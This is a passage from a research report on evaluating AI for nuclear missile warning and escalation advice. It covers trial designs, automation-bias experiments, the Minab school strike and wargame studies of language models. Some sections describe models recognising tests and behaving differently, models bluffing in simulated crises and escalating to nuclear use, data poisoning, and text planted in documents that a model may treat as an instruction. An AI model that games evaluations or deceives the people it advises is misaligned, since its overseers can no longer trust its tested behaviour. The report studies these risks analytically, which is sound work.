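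The best substitute for testing on false alarms is to run the new software alongside the existing system, giving it the same live data as the crew without anyone acting on its output. Its errors then do no harm, and the test covers a real mix of events, including causes of false alarms that no designer has thought of.

Silent running also avoids a difficulty that Salako and Muhammad describe for cars. When an alarm makes a car brake and no crash follows, investigators have to reconstruct whether the car would have crashed without braking. A silent system doesn't affect events, so within the hour people know whether a missile has landed. Silent running works less well for testing advice about escalation, because the human crew and their government still act on their own judgement. If the software recommends restraint and the government raises its alert level instead, nobody can observe what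 restraint would have achieved.

A silent trial could test the claim that software makes fewer mistakes than people, at least for routine judgements. If crews misjudged one event in 1,000 and the software one in 10,000, then over 10,000 events the crews would make about ten mistakes and the software about one. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided in the software's favour would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The trial would take ten years at 1,000 events a year, or less than two months at 6,500 a month. It doesn't require either error rate to be extremely low, but it does require some mistakes to compare. At the higher levels of the warning system, where officers dealt with 999 possible threats in seven years without passing on a false warning, there would be hardly any human errors.

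Silent running includes no attacks and few crises. Barrett and colleagues thought the most likely rate was one crisis between the United States and Russia every 50 years. At that rate, if each crisis produced 1,000 ambiguous events, collecting three million crisis events would take 150,000 years. Silent running also doesn't show how officers would react to the advice, since they do not get any.

Nobody appears to have decided how much each kind of evidence should count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, found no agreed American metrics for judging where to use AI in the nuclear command system. Participants were most comfortable with AI where there were clear measures of success, real data and human oversight.

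### An opponent who chooses the inputs

The rule of three works only if the test events are a fair sample of the events that will occur in use, and an opponent can make sure they are not. Suppose one in a billion possible inputs fools a classifier. Three million random tests would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including such an input, so the classifier would very probably pass every test. An opponent who found one of these inputs could then use it at the moment of attack.

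How easily an opponent can manipulate a system's inputs depends on the kind of input. A missile that can cross an ocean needs a large rocket, whose heat is hard to hide from a satellite or to imitate, and an attacker would also have to fool the radars. A system that bases its advice on news reports, speeches and intercepted messages is much easier to manipulate, because anyone can write text for it to read. A language model may even treat a sentence planted in a document as an instruction.

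Poisoned training data are an awkward problem in missile warning because the rival supplies many of the examples from which the software learns. Software for American satellites learns to recognise Russian launches from earlier ones, and Russia decides when, where and how to hold them. Distorting a whole test programme to mislead a foreign computer would be expensive, so it may be unlikely, but ordinary testing would probably miss it. Developers usually set aside part of their data for the final test, and if the rival has shaped all the data, the software will pass by giving the answers the rival wanted.

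Laboratory tests of a classifier also show nothing about tampering with its data links, because testers feed it clean data. The faulty chip of 1980 had much the same effect as tampering would. Officers caught that error by checking with sensors whose data came by another route. The same check would work against an intruder who didn't control both routes.

Any government that fields such a system should hire specialists to attack it, but the results are hard to convert into an error rate. If ten experts fail to fool a classifier in six months, the buyer learns something about the effort needed, but a rival state could assign 1,000 people for ten years. Cipher designers also invite the public to attack their work, which governments are unlikely to do with a nuclear warning system.

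There is little sign that research has solved these problems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 still considered the risk of data poisoning high, and its report says that hackers can make even supposedly secure models produce harmful results almost instantly. The claim about hackers applies more to chatbots, whose restrictions people can bypass with prompts, than to a classifier of missile tracks. Saltini went further and wrote that a single tampered data point can compromise a system, which is possible but seems more like a worst case than a typical one.

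For some classifiers, researchers can prove that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter the answer. Such a proof gives more assurance than millions of random tests, because it covers every input within the limit, including those an opponent would choose. But Littlewood and Strigini's objection to proofs also applies here, because the proof covers only a particular kind of change and an opponent can choose a different kind, such as launching on an unusual path or when the sun is behind the missile field.

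### Models that recognise a test

Unlike simple classifiers, language models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, perhaps because a scenario is too tidy or its details don't match the date. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results don't show how it would behave in a real crisis. Suppose such a model gave sound advice in all of 1,000 simulated crises. By the rule of three, its rate of bad advice in simulated crises is probably below 0.3 per cent, but that result puts no limit on its rate in real ones.

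A model that treats a real nuclear warning as a test may be just as dangerous as one that is more careful when it seems to be under test, which is the usual worry. Every large nuclear attack in a model's training data or trials was an exercise, a simulation or a story, so the model could reasonably treat a real warning as another one. It might then give the bold or careless advice that suits a game. Telling it that the situation was real would not help much, because exercises include the same statement.

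Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Silent running is more dependable because the model receives exactly the data it would receive in use, with nothing to mark them as a test. However, it tests the model only on events that happen during the trial, and nearly all of those are harmless.

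## Whether people advised by AI make fewer mistakes

Officers read the warning software's output and then decide for themselves, so the combined error rate of officers and software can rise even while the software improves.

Researchers call it over-reliance when officers accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measuring both, points out that people who always follow a very accurate system may perform well without relying on it appropriately, because they are only complying with it. Automation bias leads to over-reliance, both when a machine gives output and when it gives none.

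### A better adviser with a worse result

Suppose an AI adviser has to identify 10,000 unusual signals, and officers can check its answers against the raw data. The old version gets 100 signals wrong, but the officers are used to its mistakes and catch 95 of them. The new version gets only 20 wrong, but the officers have come to trust it and catch only half of its mistakes, so 10 errors get through instead of 5.

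| Adviser | Its mistakes | Share that officers catch | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| New version, officers check as before | 20 | 95% | 1 |
| New version, officers check less | 20 | 50% | 10 |

The number of mistakes that get through is the number the adviser makes multiplied by the share that officers miss. An adviser that makes a fifth as many mistakes therefore reduces that number only if officers still catch more than 75 per cent of them.

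Checking the old version turns up a mistake about once in 100 signals, and checking the new one about once in 500, so a busy crew has a good reason to check the new one less and spend the time on other work. Experiments have found a similar pattern. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

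### Pairs compared with people and machines alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39).

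They have since repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

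Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose a crew misjudges 100 of 1,000 signals and an AI system misjudges ten, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. They will disagree about 108 signals, and the AI will be right about 99 of those. If the crew settles each disagreement by a coin toss, it will make about 55 mistakes, fewer than it would alone but far more than the AI. To beat the AI, the crew would have to overrule it in more of the nine disagreements where it was wrong than of the 99 where it was right. Overruling it in just one in ten of those 99 would add about ten mistakes, and the crew could correct at most nine.

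The 2024 review found that people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If Geist and Lohn are right that AI advisers will overtake people, officers with an AI adviser will probably make more mistakes than the AI would alone, but they could still make fewer than officers without an adviser.

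These averages are a poor guide to any particular task, because more than 90 per cent of the variation in the newer results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and an average gain in performance is weak evidence about the risk of a rare mistake that could start a war. The newer review also left out simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to language-model advisers than to software that filters out false tracks.

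Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In a warning system, software could sort tracks while officers weighed the political situation and compared the sensors, instead of both giving an opinion on the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the finding is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

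### Aeroplanes, cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aeroplane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

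After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because the percentages come from a statistical model and only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

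The experiment also measured how readily people changed their answers, not whether advice made them more accurate. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether each recommendation was right. With two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss, so it could not have made anyone more accurate on average.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

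This is the best evidence so far that military users can resist bad advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain it but say they can't prove that. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets had much more experience of AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right when practising, against 52 per cent for the public. The public did barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stick to their first answer. The adjustment should account for some of this.

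Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often both groups rejected correct AI advice. They report a rate of about 45 per cent of rounds, which would suggest that under-reliance is a much bigger problem than over-reliance. But their total of 516 rounds for the cadets roughly equals the number of all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then be counted as having rejected the advice.

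The experiment could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no advice, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. The participants were also cadets, not experienced officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who are more like the people who would advise a president. He studied what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but not whether AI improved their decisions.

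### An adviser in Petrov's position

An undergraduate thesis describes an experiment much closer to nuclear warning. Its 113 participants each read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data, but the experimenter controlled its contents.

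After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the adviser put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Like Petrov in 1983, participants received an alarming message from a machine and had reasons to doubt it.

| Group | Chose to strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
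| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| Adviser that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| Adviser that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

A reliable record more than tripled the share who struck first, and one visible failure removed the effect. But the groups were small. The percentages appear to be three people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and four out of 44, so the true increase from a reliable record could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

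Participants had some reason to trust the reliable adviser. The reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods implies that, after four successes out of four, the chance of another is about 83 per cent. But participants could see all 25 indicators behind the adviser's estimate, so they could have noticed that it made no sense. An officer whose system combined thousands of inputs would find such an error much harder to notice.

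The experiment had no group with a human adviser, and participants might have followed a trusted human expert just as readily. Most reported no relevant expertise. Real officers would know that lives depended on their decision, which might make them more careful. But they would also be under more stress, and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four short examples. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with serving officers.

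### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system mistook the aircraft for a missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The usual practice of relying on the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

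The British Ministry of Defence, which investigated the loss of the Tornado, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than identifying false alarms. The Patriot crew believed a system that was wrong, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data from their ship's computer.

The Patriot crews also faced a low base rate of real missiles. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, while Iraq fired comparatively few missiles. Even a small chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile was therefore likely to cause an accident eventually, and a crew with a minute to decide was a weak safeguard.

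### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in the south-east of the country, and killed about 120 children. A United Nations mission put the total death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The missile was American, and the strike was the deadliest reported in the war (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Associated Press, 2026).

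Satellite images show that the target information was years out of date. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but by 2016 it was a school with playgrounds and brightly painted walls, separated from the base by a fence, according to the legal website Just Security.

American forces also used the Maven Smart System in the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that this software, made by Palantir, merges satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture and proposes how to strike each target. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

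Maven's part in this strike is much less certain, because the Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late November. In October it planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The available information comes from officials who spoke to the press, and their accounts have changed.

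Early on, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike on an Iranian school, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Just Security reported that a preliminary military inquiry then traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had listed the building as a military target.

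By September, officials involved in the investigation were also blaming rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven, according to IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026). *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, says that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. It adds that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about targets.

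A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and says that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Both claims could be true, and both would fit the officials' account.

If that account is right, some staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the target had been checked, when the software may never have been designed to check it. The cadet experiment could not measure this kind of automation bias. A simple rule that flagged any target without a recent image might well have saved the school, and so might a link to the analyst's note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the lack of that link as one of two central failures.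 Better image recognition would not necessarily have helped, because the label was wrong before it reached the targeting staff.

Speed may also have mattered. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the targeting performance of a cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This leaves far fewer people who might notice that a target looks wrong. Semafor reports that specialists could have compared old and new satellite images of the site, but that it was unclear whether anyone had asked them to.

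One strike can't show whether Maven made American targeting more or less accurate overall. That would require comparing the number of mistakes in similar strikes with and without it. The closest attempt is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, which analyzes early American use of AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the increase may have had other causes.

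### Remedies for over-reliance

The most direct evidence is for training people on a machine's failures, though it comes from the small experiment with the imaginary North Korean crises. Participants who had seen the adviser fail once were about as cautious in the final crisis as those who had no adviser. The British findings about the Patriot crew also suggest that such training is needed.

It is unclear how long the lesson would last, since participants saw the failure only minutes before the test. The training could also lead people to reject correct warnings, which the final crisis did not test because it included only a wrong one. Armed forces could study both questions by inserting right and wrong advice into exercises, as long as they kept the simulated data away from live displays, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

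The evidence for showing people how confident the system is is weaker. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while comparable members of the public changed theirs almost equally often for both. Trained people evidently pay attention to such information, but in this experiment it misled them, because the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. A stated probability may not prevent over-reliance either. The adviser in the North Korean crisis gave a one in three chance that no launch was coming, and nearly a third of the group that trusted it still chose to strike.

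Studies disagree about whether an AI's explanations help the people it advises. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. But *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a language model, in tasks where people predicted others' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, and found no significant change in accuracy or over-reliance. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

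The same review found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. One way to do this in a warning centre such as NORAD's would be to have the crew enter its own confidence rating before seeing the AI's. A commander could then tell whether the crew had reached the same judgement independently or had just gone along with the AI. Over time, the records would also show how often the crew and the AI were each wrong, which nobody can calculate at present.

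But the military experiments do not show that recording a judgement first reduces mistakes, because every participant in the aeroplane tasks gave an answer before seeing the advice, which left no comparison group. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts meant to make people think harder about plans and drafts written by AI, and most differences in over-reliance between the groups were not statistically significant. Office writing is very different from missile warning, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a prompt alone would help much. In a warning centre, the extra step would also take some of the few minutes available.

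An adviser built to argue the other side appears to be untested in nuclear warning. Sankaran proposes one version, software that looks only for signs of a false alarm. It could help a crew that had fixed on one explanation, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But if the software objected to every warning, officers would learn nothing from the objection itself and would have to judge its reasons in a minute or two. They might also learn to ignore it. If it were trained on the same data as the main system, it could also share that system's blind spots.

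## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

An AI adviser on escalation would probably be a large language model, and researchers have begun to test such models in simulated nuclear crises. Most of these experiments have the model play a national leader or choose a policy, rather than judge whether a warning is real. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily models escalate than of how often they are wrong.

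The first two experiments date from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with agents based on five off-the-shelf models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the experiment, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison with experts is valuable because most later studies lack one, but it measured aggression rather than accuracy, and the models are now long out of date.

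### Payne's tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play out whole crises against each other. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two imaginary states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious young president. The other has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader whom the briefing describes as unpredictable and dramatic. Both sides move at the same time. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, then chooses a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action can differ, so a model can bluff.

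The actions come from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The program assigns each option a number but shows the models only the descriptions.

| Value | Options | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Surrender, withdrawals, symbolic concessions |
| 0 | 1 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests and sanctions, up to all-out conventional war |
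| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear signals, deployments, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Tactical nuclear strikes, including one on a homeland base |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to launch a strategic nuclear attack |
| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The simulation uses random accidents to represent miscommunication and technical failure. When a model chooses an option at 125 or above, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program replaces it with one that is one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident is told it was one. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games.

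Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table includes games between copies of the same model in every row except those for wins.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
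| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1000 | Never | 14%, both by accident | 7%, by choice |
| Actions that matched signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |

When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had signalled. Once its actions reached the nuclear level, most of them went further than it had signalled. Gemini's actions differed from its signals half the time, sometimes going further and sometimes stopping short.

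GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight attempts with a deadline, but in only one of the six without one, counting both sides of its game against itself. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000, but the deadline may not be the cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. In one, the model read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

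No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. These results describe three models from before the spring of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer ones.

### What the 95 per cent counts

Reports differ on what the study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, measures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to signalling, but also quoted Payne as giving the same figure for tactical nuclear use.

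Payne reports in one part of the paper that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and in another that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games. Both figures represent 20 of 21 games, and they are compatible. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. The game without nuclear use must have been the one GPT-5.2 played against itself over an alliance dispute, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond the lowest nuclear rung.

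The figure for use is probably too high, however, because it includes every game in which a side reached 450 or above, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats rather than strikes. Payne notes that three such threats lacked the extra weight that the rules gave to threats made after someone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games in which nobody later used a nuclear weapon, the count would fall from 20 games to 17, or 81 per cent.

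The count also appears to include accidents. An accident that raises a move by three rungs turns the forward deployment of tactical weapons into a nuclear strike. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the paper's totals for each model include moves the model did not choose. This matters most for GPT-5.2, which chose options at 950 and 725 in the two games where the program raised its move to full nuclear war. Payne explains this in the text, but a reader who saw only the totals would think the model had chosen full nuclear war.

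Nuclear use also looks more common when counted by game than when counted by decision. The models made about 650 choices, and the paper lists only 28 at 450 or above that had a following turn. Others came on final turns, but most decisions in the tournament were not nuclear strikes.

### Whether the rules caused the escalation

The scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a concession widened the gap and lost ground. A large enough lead won the game outright. A side could even win by launching a full nuclear attack, because the game counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. A real leader would not consider it a victory to gain a border province and lose several cities. The models may have avoided concessions only because the scoring penalised them.

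The paper partly answers the objection that its rules encouraged escalation. Nuclear combat used up both sides' forces, so escalation had some disadvantage, and threats against cities gained little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. More importantly, the models played very differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in open-ended games even while it was losing them, so the scoring did not determine its choices. The rules could still have made all three models escalate more overall.

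League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report a small test suggesting that escalation may come from the goals a game sets. The two analysts, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear states. The players, who set their own aims and described their moves freely, avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

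League and Dawson ran three set-ups a few times each, and they do not claim that the results settle the matter. Unlike Payne's, their first two set-ups left the goals open and had no menu of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately. Those runs would be cheap, and they should come before anyone describes escalation as a general trait of language models.

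Others look for the cause in the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that there is much less writing on how to stop a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and keep their doubts private. Payne suggests that training accounts for GPT-5.2's restraint, because developers reward models for answers that human raters like. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tested them by training a model differently and rerunning the crisis.

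The wording of a prompt can change what a language model recommends. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. They also cite experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording the description of a military crisis, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. A model's advice in a crisis should not depend on the language of the prompt, whichever recommendation is right.

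### The CSIS benchmarks

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have tested models with single questions instead of games. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* contains 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three answers to choose from. Varying the countries in the scenarios produced 66,473 observations. When the only choice was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45 per cent. Both were more likely to recommend escalation to Britain and France than to the other countries compared.

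Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, launched on 3 December 2026, has 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate, with five options from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The others concern arms control, another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times.

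In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these responses were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Payne's 95 per cent is much higher than that, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, partly because it counts games that included nuclear use rather than single choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the difference could come from the scoring, the briefings, the accidents or the presence of an opponent who also escalates.

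The models often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. These mixed prompts give a rough minimum error rate, even without an answer key. If a nuclear option is either right or wrong in a given case, at least one of the five answers to each mixed prompt must be wrong, so at least 4.8 per cent of all answers (24 per cent divided by five) were wrong.

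| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear in some runs but not others | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 3% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 4% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 8% |

The true error rates could be much higher, because a model can also give the same wrong answer all five times. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. The rates could also be lower, because some scenarios may have more than one defensible answer, in which case changing the answer is not an error. The researchers also used a setting that lets answers vary between runs. A user could reduce this variation by asking many times and taking the most common answer, but that would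 not correct a consistent bias toward the wrong answer, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Choosing a steadier setting would not correct it either.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines and some threaten early nuclear use. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, significantly raising the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

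A model's answers on escalation were a poor guide to its other advice. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of responses. In a smaller trial with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

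### What the results show about error

Payne (2026) argues in *Shall we play a game?* that the models' deception and risk-taking matter because such models are starting to support human strategists. That is a good reason to study them, but these simulations don't measure how accurately the models judge a crisis, since a model playing a leader can choose a nuclear strike after reading the situation correctly, or hold back because it has misread it. The virtual-reality experiments with human volunteers have the same limitation.

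Many of those volunteers launched too, and League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action in a way real life does not. A high rate of nuclear use by models therefore can't show that their judgement is worse than people's unless people have played the same game. The nuclear benchmark has no human answers. Jensen and colleagues want to collect answers from experts. These would show how the models' preferences differ from the experts', but not who was right.

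On every turn in Payne's study, each model forecast its opponent's next action and the program then revealed the actual move, so the forecasts could be checked. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. That margin is wide at the bottom of the escalation ladder, where 50 points separate recalling an ambassador from exchanging artillery fire.

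Serious underestimates are more relevant to warning because they are roughly equivalent to misses. Claude's forecast was at least 200 points too low 6 per cent of the time, Gemini's 8 per cent and GPT-5.2's 11 per cent. Some of these errors came after an opponent had been restrained for many turns. In one game, Gemini's output mentioned that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might hide preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a threat, and GPT-5.2 then struck. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts of escalation were too low and Gemini's too high, so the two would probably need different corrections as advisers. But no human players made the same forecasts, and the opponents were other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than a foreign government.

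Another of Payne's scenarios comes close to a warning problem. Players were briefed that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Both sides apparently received this briefing, so each was warned of an attack that the other had not yet decided to make. In one game, Claude pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In another, Gemini launched a full nuclear attack on the fourth turn, after its opponent had used nuclear weapons. Claude's caution resembles good warning judgement, but the example comes from a single game, and the players had also been told that success required nuclear action.

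### An experiment with right answers

A better test would give models and trained warning officers the same ambiguous warnings, after its designers had decided the true cause of each one. Each case would contain what a warning centre might have in the first few minutes, such as infrared and radar reports, the state of the sensors, recent intelligence and the political background. Some warnings would come from simulated attacks, and others from harmless launches, natural effects, computer faults or deliberate deception. The designers would have to invent new cases, since both the models and the officers have read about Petrov and the faulty chip.

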